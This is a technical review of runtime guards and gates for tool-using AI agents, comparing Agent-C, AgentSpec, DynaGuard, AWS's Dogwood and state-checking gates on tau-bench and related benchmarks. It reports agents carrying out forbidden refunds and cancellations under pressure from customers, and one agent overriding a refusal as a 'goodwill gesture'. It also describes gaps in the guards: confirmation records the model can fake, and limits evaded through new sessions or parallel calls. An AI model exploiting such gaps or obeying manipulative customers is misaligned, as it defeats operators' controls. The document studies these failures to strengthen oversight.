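An AgentSpec rule could go further. It could trigger when the agent is about to finish, check for a receipt, and call the receipt tool itself if one is missing. But this works only if the program has the arguments the call needs.

After rules also can't refer to the output of the later call. If the agent calls the receipt tool and the tool returns an error, the agent has still satisfied the rule, even though the customer never got a receipt.

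Developers can avoid part of this problem by turning the requirement into a precondition for a later call. For example, they could forbid the agent from closing a case until the receipt tool has returned a success message. A Before rule can express this, and Agent-C can enforce it when the agent tries to close the case. However, an agent that stops without closing the case would still leave the customer without a receipt.

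### What the theorems guarantee

Kamath and colleagues prove two theorems about Agent-C. The soundness theorem is that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any new call that Agent-C returns. The other theorem is that a run that starts with an empty trace and ends normally complies with all the rules, including those that can only be judged at the end.

The second theorem doesn't cover runs that end in the error state. The soundness theorem still applies to each call in those runs, so a premature refund can't have got through, but a required later step may be missing. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many runs ended this way. The τ-bench rules they print are mostly Before rules, which an agent can't break by stopping early, so there may have been few such runs or none.

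The proofs also assume that no other process changes the state while Agent-C is using it, which is unrealistic for a busy shop, and that the functions that read the state return correct information. If the rules contradict each other, no run can comply with them.

The solver has two minutes to decide on each formula. If it runs out of time, the algorithm treats the call as forbidden. This is safer, but it can block a valid call.

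Neither theorem covers task success.

### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on all the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating the customer. They ran each experiment three times. A run counts toward their "utility" score only if the agent both followed the encoded policy and completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
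|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.69% | 100% | 25.52% | 53.31% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.33% | 100% | 17.33% | 35.83% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.88% | 100% | 71.01% | 73.62% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.33% | 100% | 38.00% | 42.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.04% | 100% | 76.52% | 80.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.00% | 100% | 42.00% | 43.54% |

The gains in utility are harder to interpret than the gains in compliance. If an unrestricted agent exchanges the right item but forgets to identify the customer first, the run scores zero for utility. If Agent-C makes the agent identify the customer and it then makes the same exchange, the run counts as a success, so the score rises even though the customer gets the same result. Kamath and colleagues don't report task success separately, so we can't tell how many more tasks the agents completed.

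With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance by 30 percentage points but utility by only 1.5 points, which is less than one of the 50 tasks. On balance, Agent-C prevented the forbidden calls, but the agent still failed the task in almost all the runs that became compliant.

Qwen3-32B gained much more, perhaps because it broke the rules so often without help. In one run with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the agent first proposed reading an order without identifying the customer. After Agent-C rejected the call, the agent looked up the customer by name and postcode, then completed the exchange correctly. A rejection seems most useful in cases like this, where the agent has missed only one step in a task it can otherwise do.

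Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, using the same model:

| Qwen3-32B with | Retail compliance | Retail utility | Airline compliance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% | 100% | 35.83% |
| AgentSpec | 84.06% | 37.39% | 79.33% | 38.67% |
| DynaGuard | 77.10% | 9.57% | 69.39% | 17.01% |

AgentSpec had a higher utility than Agent-C on the airline tasks, even though about a fifth of AgentSpec's runs broke a rule. The difference is only about one and a half tasks out of 50, and Agent-C did better with the two smaller Qwen models. Still, full compliance doesn't always produce the most successful runs. On the retail tasks, DynaGuard had a much lower utility than the agent without a guard. In a run that Kamath and colleagues describe, DynaGuard rejected many calls but still let the agent read an order without authentication.

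The comparison with AgentSpec may partly reflect how the rules were written, because Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into AgentSpec's language themselves. In one failure, the AgentSpec version let the agent try to read another customer's order. But AgentSpec's conditions can call Python code, so a developer could have added a check of who owned the order.

### Customers who ask for forbidden actions

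Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Some customers try to cancel another person's order and insist that they have forgotten which email address they used. Others refuse to identify themselves or threaten to leave a bad review.

Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 retail tasks and carried out the customer's entire harmful request in 5 of the 17. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, and the agent tried to make the refund although the policy in its prompt forbade it. On the 17 airline tasks, Claude followed the policy in 8 and carried out the entire harmful request in 2. GPT-5 followed the policy in 71% of the retail runs and 78% of the airline runs, and carried out the harmful request in 2% to 4%. Both models date from 2025,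 so current models may well resist such customers better.

With Agent-C, every model complied with the policy in every run. The harm score had to be zero as a result, because a run counts as harmful only if it also breaks the policy.

Here, too, DynaGuard was sometimes worse than no guard. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, the share of harmful runs was 19.6% with DynaGuard and 13.7% without it. The difference is only three runs out of 51, so it could be chance. AgentSpec reduced the share to 2%.

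### Time and tokens

The checks make the agent slower. On ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 44% longer than the 333 seconds it took without a guard. With AgentSpec, it took 409 seconds. Agent-C roughly doubled the time for the smaller models, for example from 149 to 331 seconds for Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks. Some of the extra time may come from agents getting further with the task rather than from the solver. Agent-C uses little additional memory, whereas DynaGuard has to run a second language model.

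Backtracking was better than resending the prompt, although both methods produced perfect compliance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with token counts averaged over the agent program's calls to the model.

| Tasks | Method | Utility | Input tokens | Output tokens | Rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Backtracking | 42.11% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail | Prompting again | 36.52% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
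| Airline | Backtracking | 39.27% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | Prompting again | 36.73% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

Developers working with closed models have to use the less efficient method. The published algorithm sends the same prompt after each rejection. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same output each time. Many of its retries may therefore have repeated the forbidden call until the error message changed the prompt. Adding the reason for the rejection to the prompt after the first failed attempt might save some of the tokens used on retries.

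### What does 100% compliance mean?

Agent-C's perfect score means that no run broke the rules as Kamath and colleagues encoded them. The soundness theorem predicts this result, so the score mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The agents may still have broken the written policy, because the encoded rules can differ from it.

One of the printed rules differs from the policy. The policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the encoded rule accepts the original method or any method whose name contains "gift_card". If the agent invented a gift-card number, the refund would comply with the rule but break the policy, and only the refund tool could still stop it.

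Agent-C checks tool calls but not the conversation, so it can't directly check events such as the customer's confirmation. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent is supposed to call once the customer has agreed. The tool only leaves an entry in the trace, which a Before rule can then check for.

This entry proves only that the model made the call. If the model misreads "I'm not sure" as agreement, or never asks at all, it can still call action_confirmed and then cancel the order. Agent-C will accept both calls, because the rule can't detect a false record. The rule does make it harder for the agent to forget the confirmation, since the agent has to take an extra step and the error message may remind it to ask.

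The entry also leaves out some of what the customer agreed to. The printed rule for cancelling an order checks the name of the action and the order number, but not the reason for the cancellation, which the policy also requires the customer to confirm.

A Before rule needs only one earlier match, so a confirmation remains valid for the rest of the run. Suppose a Before rule requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a delivery address. The customer confirms a new address, and the agent enters it. The agent could later change the address again without asking, because the old confirmation would still satisfy the rule.

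A confirmation is better evidence if it doesn't come from the model. For example, the shop's website could show the customer the exact refund and record a click on "Agree". AgentSpec has a similar option to ask the user, in which the program pauses the agent until the user decides.

The confirmation tool may also have affected the comparison with unrestricted agents. If Kamath and colleagues scored those agents by the same rules, an agent that asked the customer properly but did not call action_confirmed would have counted as non-compliant. This could partly explain why Qwen3-32B's compliance was so low without Agent-C.

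### Amazon's temporal policies

Companies can now buy a gate that takes a run's history into account. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its full release in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gate sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools and checks each request against rules written in a language called Cedar. According to AWS's security blog, the gate blocks any request that no rule permits, but it covers only calls that pass through the gateway.

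Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't express rules about order. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS addressed this in the summer with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gate uses such a rule to let an agent sell shares only if it received approval for the same stock and number of shares within the past hour.

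This approval covers more detail than Agent-C's confirmation. The rule checks that the approval tool returned "true", but the strength of that evidence depends on what the tool does. If it waits for a manager to decide, the model can't produce the approval by itself.

Dogwood can also make an approval expire once the agent has used it. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a transfer only if an approval was granted within the past hour and no transfer has been completed since that approval. The agent therefore needs a new approval for each transfer, which a simple Before rule doesn't require.

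The gate records a "request" when it authorises a call, a "response" when the tool succeeds, and an "error" when the gate denies the call or the tool fails. A prerequisite should usually refer to the response, because if a rule requires only an earlier request to look up an account, a failed lookup will satisfy it.

Spending limits, by contrast, should count requests rather than responses. InfoQ describes a case in which an agent that may transfer at most $5,000 in total sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no responses have arrived yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

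The rule for single-use approvals appears to have the same weakness, because it checks for completed transfers. If the agent sends two transfers at once after one approval, neither is complete when the gate checks the other, so both could go through. AWS advises developers to wait for one call's response before making another call that depends on it. The τ-bench policy requires the agent to make only one call at a time, so the Agent-C results provide little evidence about parallel calls.

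The gate also looks only at events within one session, and each condition can look back at most 24 hours. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session ID, so it can start a new session with an empty history. A rule that requires an earlier approval would then block the agent until it got a new approval. But for a rule that limits the number or total value of transfers, the count would restart from zero, and AWS warns that such a limit won't stop a determined caller.

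If a developer adds or changes a temporal policy, the gate ends all active sessions. An agent in the middle of a long task then has to start a new session and repeat any steps that later calls depend on.

Dogwood can't yet require that something eventually happens, though InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add such rules. Temporal rules also can't use Cedar's automated analysis, which can prove facts about a set of rules before deployment. AWS's documentation shows which sequences of calls each rule should allow or deny, but not how often agents complete their tasks under these rules.

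## When does checking the state before each write help?

Checking the database before each write helps most when the tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden call, the agent attempts such calls fairly often, and the check rarely blocks a correct one. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four small checks to the airline tasks of τ²-bench and raised a cheap model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In other tests, similar checks made no difference or lowered success, usually because one of those conditions was missing.

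### A forbidden cancellation, with and without a gate

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function with three inputs:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gate is ordinary code. It reads the database but never changes it, and it doesn't call a language model. If a developer installs several gates, the program runs them in order and the first rejection counts. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result.

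The airline's policy allows a cancellation on four grounds: the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. In one task, the customer claims to have booked that morning. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for a policy-enforcement system, gives the detail that matters, which is that the database shows a booking made 13 days earlier. If the agent believes the customer and calls the cancellation tool, the run continues in one of two ways:

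| Stage | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The tool confirms that the reservation exists. | The gate reads the booking time, cabin, insurance and flight status. |
| Decision | The tool sets the reservation to "cancelled". | None of the four grounds applies, so the gate rejects the call. |
| Reply to the agent | A normal result | The reason for the rejection |
| Database | Wrong | Unchanged |

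Agents with the gate solved this task in all 16 runs, and agents without it in at most one run out of 16. A customer's false claims can't change the gate's decision because the gate has no access to the conversation. But the customer's reason for cancelling usually appears only in the conversation, so a gate like this can check whether there is insurance but not whether it covers that reason.

### Why the failure is silent

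The cancellation tool carries out cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. The policy document warns twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*). A forbidden cancellation therefore returns the same kind of result as a permitted one, and the agent tells the customer that everything went well.

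Reddy and colleagues call this a silent wrong-state failure, meaning that the final database is wrong but no tool returned an error. In their airline tests, 78% of the observed failures were of this kind. An operator could rerun the agent after an error message, but these failures produce none, and a second run might go wrong in the same way.

That 78% also includes cases without a forbidden call. An agent that books the wrong flight, or stops before making a change the customer asked for, leaves the database wrong without causing an error.

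### What four gates changed

The first gate blocks ineligible cancellations. The second blocks baggage changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy, and the third blocks any change to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks writes to records that the agent hasn't read during the session. This gate needs both the database and a list of what the agent has read, so it goes slightly beyond the formal definition.

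Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. They then repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task and tried the gates on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

| Agent | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
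| gpt-4o-mini, first test | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates also made the small model more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all five trials (the pass^k measure from Yao and colleagues) rose from 8% to 26%, or from 4 tasks to 13.

The replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from lucky seeds. But it used the same 50 tasks, and Reddy and colleagues had chosen the four gates using gpt-4o-mini's results in this domain. They agree that freezing the gates and running them on new tasks would be a cleaner test. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker, because they didn't replicate that result and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

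If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where a gate blocked something. With gpt-4o-mini, this happened in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

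So about four fifths of the gain came from the tasks where the gates intervened. The pattern was even clearer with GPT-5.2, whose success rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on 18 such tasks and fell from 76.9% to 74.4% on the rest.

Most failures remained with the gates in place. In the first test, gpt-4o-mini failed 176 of 250 runs without gates, and the gates added 31 successes, equal to about 18% of those failures. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks picked because they are likely to lead the agent into forbidden writes, the gain was 30 points.

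### Some agents rarely attempt a forbidden write

Zhang and colleagues tested a gate on the same airline domain with two open-weight models. A model converted the policy into 16 rules, which a program checked against the database before each write. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 39% of runs without the gate and 54% with it. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-35B went from 73% to 75.5%, a gain that could be due to chance.

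The results differed because the two agents made different kinds of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues applied the rules to the runs without a gate and found at least one call that the rules would have blocked in 24% of Qwen3-235B's runs, but in only 3.5% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Most of the mistakes by Qwen3.6-35B, the newer model, were wrong flights, payment details or passenger data in changes that the policy allowed.

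A similar explanation probably applies to the results in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which tested a gate on five Qwen models in all three τ²-bench domains. Without the gate, only 28 of 1,390 runs included forbidden calls that changed the database. With it, no call that the encoded policy forbids went through, but success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When forbidden writes are this rare, a gate can still be worth having for the harm it prevents, but it can't raise the success rate much.

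### How often was each gate right?

Reddy and colleagues checked every blocked call against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as false if the solution makes that write and as correct if it doesn't. They audited five gates, the four in their final set plus one for basic-economy tickets. The last column shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when they removed that row's gate from the five.

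| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

The cancellation gate was right every time, while the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. The baggage gate was one of the final four gates, so the 12-point gain already reflects any harm it did. Both gates are deterministic, which makes their mistakes easier to reproduce but not less frequent.

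Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the improvement, but the last column supports this only modestly. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, and removing the passenger gate, which had no false blocks, raised it by 4. Differences this small may be due to chance, or another gate may have caught some of the same cancellations.

A good score in such an audit can also be misleading if the standard for comparison contains the same error as the gate. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn the airline policy into gates. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows cabin upgrades. Agents make both changes with the same tool, and the gate blocked both. When the researchers checked 228 blocked airline calls against separate hand-written rules, the rules also prohibited all 228, because they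 too treated every use of that tool as a flight change. The researchers found the false blocks only when they compared individual refusals with the full policy and the run records.

### What false blocks cost a good agent

False blocks do the most damage to an agent that already follows the rules. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks calls with generated Python code, on the 50 airline tasks. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the tasks and make a change in the other 26. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved in all four trials.

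| Agent | Refusal tasks without guard | Refusal tasks with guard | Change tasks without guard | Change tasks with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 19 | 6 | 3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused reliably in 23 of the 24 refusal tasks, so ToolGuard could improve only one of them. It improved that one, but the agent then failed eight change tasks that it had solved without the guard. Kang and colleagues used ToolGuard as a baseline for their own method, and a more carefully written set of checks might have done better. A developer should still measure how often an agent breaks the rules without a guard before deciding how many wrongly blocked calls to accept.

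### After the refusal

In one airline task, a gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five trials. GPT-5.2 did worse with gates than without them on three tasks in which gates fired.

A refusal sometimes means that a call came too early. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the reference solution first upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes its flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate refused because the database still showed a basic-economy ticket. Unlike Agent-C, this gate kept no record of earlier calls, but it could catch the wrong order because the missing step would have changed the database.

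The agent is more likely to take the missing step if it knows what is missing. Reddy and colleagues always gave a reason with each rejection, so they can't tell how much of their gain came from the block and how much from the explanation. Sankar and colleagues tested the explanation separately by comparing agents that learned only that the call had not run with agents that also learned which rule they had broken and received a hint. With the explanation, blocked calls across the five models fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

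Those shares are low partly because some of the refused actions should never happen. Overall task success was 68.9% with the refusal alone and 70.9% with an explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance. An explanation is very easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Two tests in which gates added nothing

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates in two places where they expected no benefit. The first was τ²-bench's online shop, where the tools mostly enforce the rules themselves. For example, the tool for cancelling an order returns an error unless the order is pending and the reason is valid. On eight shop tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 succeeded with them. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the researchers trace most of it to a bug that made the gates block corrected calls the tools would have accepted.

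The second was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of how well models call functions. A gate that checked calls against the tool schemas never fired in 200 tasks, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Bad calls in BFCL generally return an error, so there are few silent failures to prevent. But this is a rather weak test of action rules in general. Reddy and colleagues found that most errors in BFCL involved calls in the wrong order or a mismatch with the state, and a schema check doesn't test for either.

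Successful runs in the shop can include broken rules, because the shop's tools don't check the customer's consent. In the NOMOS experiments, a gate for the shop left the success rate almost unchanged (52.4% without it, 50.2% with it). But 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate broke a rule, compared with 11 of 229 with it. In most of these runs, the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once.

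How serious this is depends on how one reads the policy. The share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8% if each change needs its own "yes", but barely changed, from 47.1% to 47.8%, if one "yes" can cover several announced changes.

Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark in which gates should help and did not find one. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks. Its tools are permissive, but its tasks rarely give an agent reason to break a rule, and only one of five trial gates fired. Their main result therefore rests on 50 tasks from a single airline.

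### What if the gate crashes?

A gate's own code can fail, for instance when a record lacks a field the code requires. In that case, Reddy and colleagues let the call through and log the error, an approach known as failing open. This prevents a bug in the gate from blocking correct calls, but the gate then stops a forbidden write only if its code runs properly.

Sankar and colleagues' gate fails closed, meaning it refuses a call if the data for any relevant rule is missing or malformed. In NOMOS, the outcome when data is missing depends on how the rule is worded, so two wordings that seem equivalent can behave differently. A rule of the form "block unless the customer has confirmed" blocks the call when the confirmation status is missing, whereas "block if the ticket is basic economy" lets the call through when the ticket type is missing.

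Failing open is reasonable for a change an employee can easily reverse. For a payment or a cancellation, failing closed is usually better if someone can take over when the gate breaks. Otherwise, one faulty gate could stop every refund in the shop.

### Would a simpler remedy have worked?

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt, or having the agent review its plan before acting, would have helped as much. They argue that a stronger prompt can't help when a customer lies, because the agent is then applying the right rule to false facts.

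Zhang and colleagues' experiments cast some doubt on that argument. Besides the gate, they tried two milder methods with Qwen3-235B, both of which could still allow a forbidden write. One added relevant facts from the database, such as the age of a booking, to the results of the agent's calls. The other refused a forbidden write once but allowed it if the agent repeated it.

| Method | Success | Forbidden writes carried out in 100 runs |
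|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts shown | 52% | 4 |
| Refusal that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The three methods are too close to rank by success. Showing the facts achieved most of the improvement without blocking anything, so the agent often did the right thing once it could see the correct booking date. The argument for the gate depends on the last column. In one run where the agent could override the refusal, the simulated customer claimed that an employee had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead with it as a "goodwill gesture".

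Kang and colleagues tested self-review with GPT-5.4 by requiring the agent to check its own call against the policy and a checklist before each write. The share of tasks that it solved in all four trials rose from 46% to 50%, within one task of the 52% reached with ToolGuard's coded checks. A separate call to the same model, acting as an independent checker, raised it to 58%.

### Should the rule go in a gate or in the tool?

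If a developer can change the tool, the case for putting the rule inside it is strong. Reddy and colleagues recommend either doing this or leaving out the gate when the tool already enforces the rule. A check inside the cancellation tool applies to every program that calls it, including programs without a gate. The tool can also check and change the record in a single database transaction, so nobody can alter the booking between the two steps. The developer also has only one copy of the rule to maintain. The bug in the shop experiment came from a second copy that was stricter than the first.

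Developers often can't add the check to the tool itself, because the tool belongs to another company or because other departments depend on how it works now. A supervisor may also be allowed to make exceptions that an agent may not, and a check in the tool would block both.

A separate layer also has practical advantages. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. It can hold a risky call until a person approves it, keeps a signed log of every decision, and typically delays a call by about 8 milliseconds. The gate mainly looks for attacks hidden in a call's arguments and doesn't check business rules, but a cancellation rule could use the same kind of layer. The gate wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and it can't stop calls that bypass the software it monitors.

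Some rules are hard to build into the tool. The cancellation tool receives a reservation number but not the history of the run, so it can't check whether the agent read the record first or asked the customer to confirm. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A gate can't check these from the database alone either, because it needs the trace and, for some rules, the conversation as well.

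A rule about the record, such as which tickets a customer may cancel, therefore belongs in the tool if the developer can put it there and it applies to every caller. A rule about what the agent did before the call belongs in a gate with access to the run's history. If a company wants both layers to check the same rule, the gate should call the same code as the tool, so that the two checks stay consistent.

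## Why do steps still go out of order in long procedures, and does blocking help?

Steps go out of order in long procedures partly because there are more chances for a mistake, and partly because one mistake makes the next more likely. Blocking out-of-order calls improves the order. But in the most detailed test so far, which used invented arithmetic procedures, blocking with a warning also lowered the share of correct answers for five of the seven models.

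### How small error rates add up

In the KnowAgent experiments, 1.23% of KnowAgent's actions and 3.54% of ReAct's were misordered. Suppose that each action in a longer run has the same chance *p* of being misordered, whatever happened before it. The chance that a run of *N* actions contains at least one misordered action is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*:

| Actions in the run | *p* = 1.23% | *p* = 3.54% |
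|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 12% | 30% |
| 50 | 46% | 84% |
| 100 | 71% | 97% |

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models written arithmetic procedures and asked for the final value, without any tools. Average accuracy fell from 63% for procedures of 5 steps to 20% for procedures of 95 steps. If every step had failed independently at the same rate, accuracy at 95 steps would have been about 0.02%. The actual decline was much smaller, probably because the average combines fairly reliable models with models that fail at almost any length.

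Errors also cluster within a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs, mostly by agents that repaired software or operated a computer. In the software tasks, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In the computer-operation tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These figures include all kinds of wrong steps, not only misordered ones.

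Based on the software figures, about 4.8% of the steps in a long run would be wrong. If those errors were independent, 91% of 50-step runs would contain at least one. Because the errors cluster, only about 78% of runs would contain any, but those runs would contain more errors on average.

Some of this clustering may arise because hard tasks produce many errors and easy tasks produce few. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point but also cites an experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that is harder to explain by task difficulty. The researchers gave a model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, then inserted wrong answers into its history. The model became less accurate at later steps.

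Rahman and colleagues also used language models to judge whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. Only 35% of the faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, were new, compared with 69% of the reasoning errors. If an agent wrongly believes it has already identified the customer, a gate can reject each premature call, but the false belief may remain and cause the next one.

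For this reason, an agent's ability to recover may matter more than how often it goes wrong. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the share rises to about 60%. Halving the rate of new errors instead raises it only to about 30%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rejection that helps an agent correct itself could be much more useful than one that only stops a call.

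### AgentLTL's rules about traces

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested directly whether agents keep the steps of a procedure in order. AgentLTL, released in July, is a language for writing rules about traces. It adapts linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The language has three main components:

- Basic statements describe calls. For example, Called(read_order) is true if the agent called that tool at least once, and InOrder(read_order, issue_refund) is true if the trace contains a refund somewhere after a reading of an order.
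- Temporal operators include G for "always" and F for "eventually". The rule G(issue_refund → F send_receipt) requires a receipt at some point after every refund.
- Quantifiers apply a rule to every item in a list. For example, the agent must process every number that an earlier tool returned.

A program can check these rules without using a language model. The rules' names can mislead. AgentLTL's Before rule, unlike Agent-C's, is false if either call is missing, so an agent that rightly declined a refund would break it. The rule also compares only the first call to each tool, so a second refund without a new confirmation would still satisfy it. A separate rule can compare later calls, such as the second confirmation with the second refund.

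### How the compliance score works

Each rule κ has a weight *w*. If *G* is the full set of rules for a procedure and *V* is the set that the trace τ violates, the compliance score is:

*C*(τ, *G*) = 1 − (Σ *w* over *V*) / (Σ *w* over *G*)

The score is 1 if the agent follows every rule and 0 if it breaks them all. Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers:

| Layer | What a rule in this layer checks | Weight |
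|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent took the required branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2 |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | The agent used the values that the task gave it | 1.5 |
| 3. Global order | The trace contains the whole sequence of calls in order | 4 |
| 4. Pair order | One particular call came before another | 3 |
| 5. Call counts | The agent called a tool the right number of times | 3 |
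| 6. Exact arguments | All arguments are right, including those calculated from earlier results | 1 |

Suppose a refund procedure has one rule in each layer, so the weights add to 14.5. An agent that issues the refund before asking for confirmation breaks the global-order and pair-order rules and scores 1 − 7/14.5 = 0.52. An agent that makes every call in order but calculates the wrong amount breaks only the last rule and scores 0.93.

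Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight because one arithmetic mistake can make every later argument wrong. That is sensible for measuring whether an agent follows a procedure. But a shop might consider refunding the wrong amount as serious as refunding without confirmation, and would then need different weights.

### Twelve procedures with arithmetic tools

The benchmark has 12 procedure templates at five levels of difficulty, and a correct run takes 2 to 50 tool calls. The templates include loops, branches, lists whose items the agent must process one by one, and combinations of these. They imitate common agent tasks, such as fetching search results page by page.

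The tools have uninformative names and do simple arithmetic. In one template, the agent calls tool_a with 1, then 2, and so on. It adds each result to a total, doubling odd results first, and stops when the total reaches a target. For example, if the target is 10 and the first two calls return 2 and 5, the total is 2 + 10 = 12 and the agent should stop after the second call.

For each task, a program carries out the procedure and generates the rules from its own trace. Elkoussy and Perez ran each model 360 times without enforcing the rules. The table shows the share of checks the models passed in five of the six layers.

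| Model | Branching | Arguments from the prompt | Global order | Pair order | Exact arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.862 | 0.992 | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.944 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.996 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.957 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.292 | 0.489 | 0.948 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.153 | 0.312 | 0.961 |
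| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.652 | 0.741 | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.869 | 0.939 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.830 |

All seven models did worst on global order. Most models chose the right tools and arguments, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash the main exception. The models also passed between 86% and 98% of the call-count checks, so missing calls probably don't explain most of the ordering failures.

### Shortcuts and batched calls

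Elkoussy and Perez think the models take shortcuts when it becomes laborious to follow a procedure exactly. An agent may make several calls in one step instead of waiting for each result, or skip a lookup and answer from memory.

Batching, or making several calls together, is consistent with the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the global-order checks. Batching is harmless if the calls don't depend on each other, but it goes wrong if a later call needs an earlier result, because the agent has to guess that result.

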